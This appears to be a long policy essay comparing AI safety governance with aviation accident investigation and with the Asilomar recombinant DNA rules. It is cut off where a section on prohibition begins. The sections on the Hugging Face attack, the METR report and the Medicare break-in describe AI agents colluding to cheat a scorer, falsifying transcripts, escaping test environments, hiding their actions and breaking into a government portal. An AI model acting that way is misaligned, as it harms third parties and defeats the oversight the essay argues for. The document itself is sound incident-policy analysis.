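Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, told The Straits Times that safety investigations exist to find out what happened and stop it happening again, not to assign blame. He called this learning culture "particularly relevant to AI". Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, credit groups of companies with a key role in making aviation and nuclear power safer. Most of their recommendations are for AI's equivalents, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers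 set up. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* made an earlier version of the argument and proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns.

### Investigations that do not assign blame

ICAO, the UN's aviation body, adopted the international rules for investigating crashes in 1951 as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. Investigators get unrestricted access to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and they should publish a final report within 12 months if they can.

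Accident investigations keep blame out because a pilot who fears prosecution will say as little as possible, which leaves the next crew without the information. Police and regulators can still open their own cases, but Annex 13 restricts their use of witness statements and cockpit recordings.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the board often has to examine decisions by the FAA, which is part of that department. Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire.

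The board can demand documents and testimony. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to help, because they know the aircraft best, but it stays in charge and excludes their lawyers and insurers. It can't fine anyone or write rules, so it exerts influence by publishing its findings and recommending changes. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation it receives within 90 days.

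### What makes people report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded with a national reporting program, but pilots had little reason to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now covers more than a million incidents, according to *Safer Together* (2023), a study of shared accident data in construction. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

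A pilot who has broken a rule can use that slip to avoid a fine or a suspension, on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

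The immunity is limited, because the FAA can still put the violation on record. Even so, this kind of protection can make people much more willing to report. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept reports confidential and ruled out punishment for most honest mistakes, and the controllers filed more than 900 in the first year.

Pilots also have other motives to report their mistakes. They share the risk with their passengers, so they benefit when somebody fixes a hazard. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports, which shows pilots that someone reads them. Pilots also know that radar or a flight recorder may reveal a mistake even if they don't report it.

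An AI engineer has weaker reasons to report than a pilot does. Someone who tells an outside body about a badly configured test gains little and may breach a confidentiality agreement. AI engineers have no license for a regulator to suspend, so the regulator cannot offer to waive a suspension in exchange for a report. They need protection from their employers, which ASRS was not designed to give.

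### Pooled flight data and joint fixes

Investigations and reports show what went wrong in single cases. To find patterns, American airlines also pool data from their flight recorders, on the understanding that the FAA will use it only for safety, not for punishment. An airline may dismiss one odd landing at an airport, but the pooled data may show that several airlines have the same problem there.

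The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses such findings to choose safety fixes. Government and industry founded it in the late 1990s, and its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA. They identify the most common causes of fatal accidents, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground. They then estimate how much each possible fix would reduce the risk and agree on which to adopt. Most of the fixes are voluntary.

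CAST measures its results by fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people aboard who died. If one crash kills everyone aboard and another kills a fifth, the total is 1.2, which over ten million flights is a risk of 0.12 per million flights. By this measure, the risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. CAST's fixes cannot be credited with the whole drop, since airlines also bought newer aircraft and regulators wrote new rules in those years. Fatal accidents were also already so rare that one more or one fewer would have changed the figure noticeably.

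AI has only the beginnings of this. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave it access to internal models and unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped their test environments or faked their results, and some had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has also reported that agents escaped while trying to cheat on their tasks. But the companies took part voluntarily, and AI has no body like CAST to agree on fixes and check whether they worked.

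### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face led to the closest thing AI has had to a major accident investigation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity test, used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

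OpenAI investigated itself and published a report. It also gave access to three outsiders, two from METR and Greenblatt from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to the statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. OpenAI did not pay them.

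An aviation-style body would have been entitled to early notice. In this case, the victim raised the alarm. At least a week passed before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI has since said that agents in training had been using unauthorized message boards since May. If it had noticed this at the time and been required to report it, outsiders could have learned of this warning sign about two months before the attack.

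The investigators also had less access than the NTSB has. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned repairs would be enough. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so the investigators could not follow that either.

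The investigators also could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They read the transcripts largely with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5% of the activity. Plane crash investigators take control of the wreckage, but here OpenAI kept control of the evidence and chose which parts to show the investigators.

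An AI transcript is also easier to doubt than a flight recording. More than 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately falsified, though the examples Greenblatt saw were obvious trials. The investigators found no agent that had managed to change the original record. An aviation-style body would want developers to keep that record where no agent could reach it.

The outside investigators published their findings, which is more than most companies allow after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. That is fair, but OpenAI could refuse an outside investigation next time, while an airline can't refuse one by the NTSB.

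### The Medicare break-in

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then took public and non-public files from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

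OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September. It had taken almost eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, and it took another four to tell anyone. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

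A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to report the breach by about 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner than it did. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. To discover breaches sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents as they work. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now does this in real time and gives notice before it fully understands an incident. He said this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, a Polish account that draws on the BBC.

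The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. In aviation, an airline knows exactly which office to call, and that office has investigators on duty.

OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, but the company decided what to offer. An aviation-style body could have demanded the agent's full transcript and asked whether the same model had done similar things elsewhere. It would also have published its conclusions. The Australian government ran a rapid review and released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Much of the detailed timeline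 is public only because a senator asked for the emails and text messages.

### Learning from near misses

The main objection to copying this system is that aviation could learn from a series of crashes that each did limited damage, and AI developers may not get as many chances. If a model helped someone release a deadly pathogen, or permanently escaped its developer's control, the first accident could also be the worst. Shahidi draws a similar lesson from aviation's history and urges AI developers to build their safety system before a catastrophe happens.

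Defenders of the learning system reply that people can learn the same lessons from near misses, with much less harm. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the incidents in aviation databases as precursors or near misses that expose weaknesses. The United crew of 1974 had found the fatal flaw in the approach to Washington without killing anyone. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents are near misses in this sense. Nobody died, but in both, agents broke through barriers to reach a minor goal, behavior that would matter far more in a more capable system.

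The reply is good, but it depends on someone recognizing the near miss and acting in time. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew struggled with a Boeing 737 MAX whose faulty sensor kept triggering an automatic system that pushed the nose down. They landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but their report left out important details. The next day the same fault brought down the same aircraft and killed all 189 people aboard.

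Sometimes safety data exist but nobody examines them. After the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the NTSB found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the airport.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder with AI. An aircraft investigator can often trace a failure to a cracked part or a misleading chart, but an AI agent's bad action can have several explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone does not prove that a model meant to defy its developer, since it may have acted for benign reasons. The cause matters because a simple filter may stop a mistake, but a model that is deliberately evading its limits will evade the filter too.

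*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting the causes of incidents into three types. The cause can be in the system itself, such as dangerous material in its training data; in the situation, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email the agent reads; or in the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's actions, documents about the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep this material and hand it over on request.

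METR wants outside investigators to go further by running the models involved and searching the training data for similar behavior. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then a company may have replaced the model, but the findings would still be useful if they concern a training method the company still uses.

People can learn only from near misses that someone detects. The agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, which made them easier to study than a model that hid its actions well. The most dangerous failures might produce the fewest reports, which weakens the case for relying on the learning system alone. It is also a reason to start the system soon, while failures are still small and fairly easy to spot.

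### What AI companies have to report

The AI laws on the books mostly require reports of serious harm. The table compares them with the rules for American aviation.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Accidents, and listed dangerous events even if nobody is hurt | Immediately |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from theft or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
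| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

The Medicare break-in would probably have fallen outside California's definition, because nobody was injured and the agent got past a government's barriers rather than its developer's. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because the law covers deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Airlines avoid this kind of argument because the NTSB's list includes any fire in the air, whatever it might have led to.

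None of these laws creates an independent body to find the causes of incidents and publish them. California will release an anonymized yearly summary of the reports it receives, which may reveal trends but can't explain a particular failure. The state does give individuals some protection. Employees who work on safety can report a catastrophic danger without retaliation, and large developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

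*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting also changes how companies behave, because outside experts can check developers' claims, which gives less careful firms a reason to invest in safety. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose break-ins by their agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting them.

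Australia may be the first country to write a law in response to these incidents. The parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That would help with near misses that a company does not want to report. On 10 November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations of the government's own review and said they included mandatory reporting, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start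 date.

The review also asks officials to consider a new crime of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report incidents, which is the problem Annex 13 and ASRS were meant to solve. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reporting, says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not published the terms.

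The FAA already has an arrangement of this kind with airlines. A company that discovers it has broken a rule can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out some other way, and then fixes the problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI came forward before the government had noticed anything, but its four-week delay would have been hard to call prompt.

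## The case for self-regulation by scientists: recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA research to prevent a kind of accident that had never happened, whereas many aviation safety rules followed crashes. The biologists stopped some of their own experiments, met to agree on conditions for resuming them, and then worked under rules that Congress never made into law. Their experience is the main precedent for letting the people who develop a technology set its limits.

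Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species in a test tube. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The added piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Biologists worried that even one gene might make a harmless bacterium produce a toxin, resist antibiotics or cause cancer.

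### From a phone call to federal rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called him to object that altered bacteria might escape and give people cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA.

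By 1973 combining DNA from different organisms had become much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire that June, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA in a way that let the pieces join. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* published their letter in September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the work. In July 1974 he and his committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

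Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that all scientists observed it, including those who thought it unnecessary.

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 people came, including 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists argued a good deal. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict rules the group proposed.

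On the last morning the participants voted on a sentence from the biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly all agreed. They then approved the organizers' whole statement, with four or five people voting against it. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

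NIH issued its full Guidelines on 23 June 1976, after its committee had debated three versions and the public had commented. The accompanying environmental statement, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), acknowledges how little anyone knew and that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

### Matching the barrier to the danger

The Guidelines banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. For the rest, they required stronger containment where the estimated danger was greater. Talbot describes four levels of physical containment:

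- P1 is an ordinary microbiology laboratory of the kind every hospital has.
- P2 adds ventilated safety cabinets for certain steps.
- P3 adds, among other things, an airflow that draws air into the laboratory, so that less can drift out.
- P4 confines all the work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them.

The second kind of barrier was the bacterium itself. Brenner and others at Asilomar argued for using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. K-12 with approved carriers for the foreign DNA counted as level EK1. For EK2, biologists weakened it further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 required more evidence that the weakening worked.

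The probabilities of getting past each barrier multiply. Suppose a flask holds 100 billion bacteria and the laboratory's precautions let one in a million escape, or 100,000 bacteria. The EK2 standard allowed no more than one in 100 million to keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. The expected number of survivors is therefore at most 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.001 per flask, or one for every thousand flasks. As with an aircraft's backup systems, this calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. But a careless laboratory is more likely both to spill a flask and to contaminate it with ordinary *E. coli*, which might pick up the foreign DNA and survive. Grace also notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

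A scientist found the required level mainly by looking up where the DNA came from. These were the 1976 rules for putting random fragments of an organism's DNA into K-12:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Laboratory-bred fruit flies | P2 and EK1 |
| Rats and other mammals, except primates | P3 and EK2 |
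| Humans and other primates, adult tissue | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The reasoning was that DNA from closer relatives of humans was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. The last row shows that a scientist could compensate for a less secure laboratory by using a weaker bacterium.

Research on insulin shows what this meant in practice. A team that wanted to copy the insulin gene from rats needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted the human gene, which fell in the bottom row. NIH had not approved any EK3 host, so the team needed a P4 laboratory, and hardly any existed. In September 1978 Gilbert and his colleagues flew to Porton Down, a British site known for germ-warfare research, to borrow one. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material. Scientists working with the young company Genentech produced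 human insulin first, using a gene they had built from chemicals. A synthetic gene could not contain a hidden human virus, so the rule for human tissue did not apply.

The scientist in charge of a project proposed its containment level, and a biosafety committee at the university checked the proposal. Nationally, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee approved new host bacteria and advised NIH on the rules. It began as a group of 14 scientists. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From that year, each biosafety committee also had to include at least two people from outside the institution. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding.

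### How the rules were loosened

Relaxing a safety rule can be as hard as making one, because whoever signs the change will get the blame if something goes wrong. NIH relaxed its rules by gathering evidence and arguing in public. In June 1977 a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH published revised rules for comment that September and a further proposal the following July, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*. It mailed the July proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing.

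The December 1978 revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones. It also let anyone propose further changes, which the advisory committee discussed in open meetings. NIH then amended the rules about every three months over the next few years.

NIH also paid for experiments on the risk itself. In one, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus alone. They did the work in a P4 laboratory, under rules that let researchers test a danger while still guarding against it.

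Some of the original structure survives. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says compliance is mandatory at every institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research. A few experiments still need NIH's approval in advance, including some that transfer drug resistance to microbes, one of the concerns in Berg's letter. But in 2018 NIH proposed ending duplicate oversight of gene therapy trials, and in 2019 it turned the national committee into a broader advisory body on new biotechnologies.

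### Why scientists went along with it

The field was small. Many of its leading figures attended Asilomar, and most of the participants knew one another. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result and would have angered colleagues who had kept their word.

The halt was also short and narrow. Berg's letter named particular experiments and promised a meeting within months, so laboratories paused only some of their work, for about seven months. Grace reports that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

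NIH's funding mattered more once the Guidelines were in force, because the agency paid for most of the research and almost every academic biologist therefore had to follow its rules. Even so, in early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing competitors to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that autumn.

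Finally, the scientists feared that somebody else would write the rules. On the last evening at Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described the lawsuits they might face if their work hurt anyone, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up regulating them. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to reach an agreement. Members of Congress did later propose legislation. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, though none reached the floor of either chamber.

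Companies were outside NIH's control unless they took its money. Some sent people to Asilomar (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*), and Fredrickson's list of participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle. NIH created a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980. Grace found that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. This supports the case for self-regulation, although by then the rules were loosening and cost less to obey.

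In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) call the result of Asilomar four decades of successful self-regulation, which they credit to the scientists' willingness to pause exciting work and their openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. But the scientists had the backing of a federal agency, and a purely voluntary code would have been much harder to sustain after 1975.

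### What the scientists left out

Critics object more to who chose the questions than to the rules. During the conference, an activist group called Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that biologists alone could not regulate this work wisely. Its signers, some of them molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger role. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

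The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, defended this choice, writing that those possibilities were still far off, while laboratories were already planning the experiments that might endanger people's health. Berg and David Baltimore, another organizer, thought the meeting had succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions.

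In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret program that went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Safeguards such as physical containment and weakened bacteria protect people against accidents, but they don't stop a government that wants a dangerous organism.

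Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, takes the criticism further in an essay for the conference's 50th anniversary, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He thinks self-governance can win the public's acquiescence for a while but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, writing with Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in 2015, argued that the conference had defined risk so narrowly that it left out questions people cared about. Some of those questions came back in the fights over genetically modified crops.

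Berg, by contrast, wrote that the public trusted the scientists because they were the first to raise the alarm about their own work. Both accounts may be right, since people can trust scientists to report a danger without trusting them to decide alone what to do about it.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether outsiders could contribute. In 1976 its city council halted all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. Its members had no stake in the research and knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they reached much the same conclusion as the experts and recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions.

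### Was the danger real?

Grace examined whether Asilomar deserves its reputation as a case of scientists preventing a disaster. She concluded that the scientists achieved most of their goals, but that the dangers were close to non-existent. Berg agreed about the dangers, writing that by 2004 researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Experts disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 could have known the dangers were so small. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published Grace's study, notes that it did not have her conclusions separately vetted.

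Preparing for an unlikely disaster can still be sensible, but the low risk limits what we can learn from Asilomar. It shows that scientists will accept a brief, partial halt while they investigate a danger. They never had to give up a valuable line of research permanently because it proved dangerous, and Grace found reasons to doubt that they would have. Many wanted above all to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and some held that nobody should ever restrict science. Scientists also tended to see the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

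Grace adds a thought experiment about the containment rules, in which organisms escape about once a month and better precautions halve the chance. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilization. Graded containment therefore works best when a single failure is survivable.

The usual story is right in one respect, because the conference improved general laboratory safety at a time when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Fredrickson describes how researchers in the field's early days, more than a decade before the conference, moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

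### Later pauses in biology

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a moratorium that scientists call on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. The model is famous but has few examples. The paper counts at least two, with several other contenders.

The closest later case involved bird flu. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, reported that they had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year. Berg had put off his experiment, but the flu researchers paused only after the two teams had made their viruses.

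The US government imposed the next pause itself. In the summer of 2014, mistakes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments likely to make these viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals.

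The pause lasted until December 2017. A federal panel then began reviewing proposed research that was likely to create a more dangerous version of a virus with pandemic potential, before the government decided whether to fund the work. The panel could review only the projects that funding agencies sent it, and they sent only a handful over the next several years.

After COVID-19, a dispute over whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan made gain-of-function research a far more political subject. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries without adequate oversight, and suspended federal funding for it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline. He also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which funding conditions had never applied to.

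Over these 13 years, control passed from the researchers to their funders and then to the president. Midway through this period, Baskin and colleagues acknowledged that recent events seemed to show scientists could not regulate themselves, but they looked to the 1970s for evidence that self-regulation was at least possible.

The warning about mirror life in December 2024 came much earlier in the technology's development. The 38 scientists who issued it thought nobody would be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years. They feared that such an organism could infect people, animals and plants while escaping the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

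The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also rejected the remedy chosen at Asilomar, which was to study weakened bacteria under containment. They argued that people make mistakes even in the most secure laboratories, and that somebody could undo any weakness built into the organism. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that doing so would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. Biologists in the 1970s could relax their rules as results came in, but researchers cannot get such results from mirror bacteria without first making the organism they are trying to prevent.

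### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

AI researchers have borrowed Asilomar's name and location as well as its ideas. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference there on beneficial AI. According to CSER (2017), a Cambridge University research center whose founders took part, it was a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The participants kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Many people signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

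One principle calls for AI's risks to be subject to mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". This is also the central idea of the NIH Guidelines, but the principle lacks their levels, list of experiments and committees. Another principle is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The signers could agree to both principles without changing how they worked.

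In March 2023 the same institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 10,000 people signed its letter, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, but no leading developer announced a pause. The biologists of 1974 were asking colleagues to join them in deferring experiments that several of them would otherwise have been doing, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter were not training such systems.

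Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in September 2023, come closer to how the NIH system worked. They are modeled on biosafety levels, which grew out of P1 to P4. In biology today, level 1 covers harmless strains such as K-12, level 3 covers tuberculosis and level 4 covers Ebola. In Anthropic's original scheme, level 1 covered systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine offers. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

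Each level had two sets of safeguards. One protected the model's parameters from theft, which is the nearest equivalent to keeping an organism inside the laboratory. The other limited what users could do with the model. This has no real counterpart in the NIH rules, because laboratories do not offer their organisms to millions of customers. AI developers have also looked for something like a weakened host. For example, a model trained without detailed material on dangerous viruses might do less harm if stolen, provided the thief could not easily train it on that material.

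Assigning the level is harder for AI. A scientist can usually look up an organism's biosafety level before starting work, because people have seen the diseases it causes. Anthropic has to test each model after training it, and the tests may not show which level the model needs. The company applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

In 1976, no one could measure how dangerous a new recombinant bacterium would be, so biologists judged the risk by how closely the DNA's source was related to humans, much as legislators now use the amount of computation that goes into training a model. This measure was crude but cautious, and experiments later let biologists relax the restrictions based on it. AI developers cannot assume the same will happen, because each new generation of models is more capable than the last, and the evidence may well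 justify tighter restrictions.

The two systems also differ in who defines and assigns the safety levels. A biologist who thought an experiment belonged at P2 had to follow a national table and convince a local committee. Anthropic wrote its own table, tested its own models and assigned the levels itself. A closer copy of the NIH system would give those jobs to a body with authority over all developers, and would require the developers to give outsiders a say.

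Fountain (2026) raised the comparison again in October 2026, asking on NPR in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Some conditions of 1974 are present today. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and Congress is again considering several bills.

The greatest difference between recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and AI research today is who pays for the work. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg asked whether another meeting like Asilomar could settle newer controversies. According to Quartz, he argued that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s belonged to public institutions, so they could meet and speak freely. He saw economic self-interest in many later disputes. Quartz extends the point to AI, where most leading researchers work for private companies that keep their methods secret.

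The biologists also had commercial motives. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment that put animal DNA into bacteria heightened fears about safety and encouraged entrepreneurs. But most of the field depended on grants, and NIH could withhold them from anyone who ignored the rules. Frontier AI companies raise their money from many investors and customers, none of whom has NIH's power over the whole field.

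## The case for prohibition: human cloning and heritable gene editing

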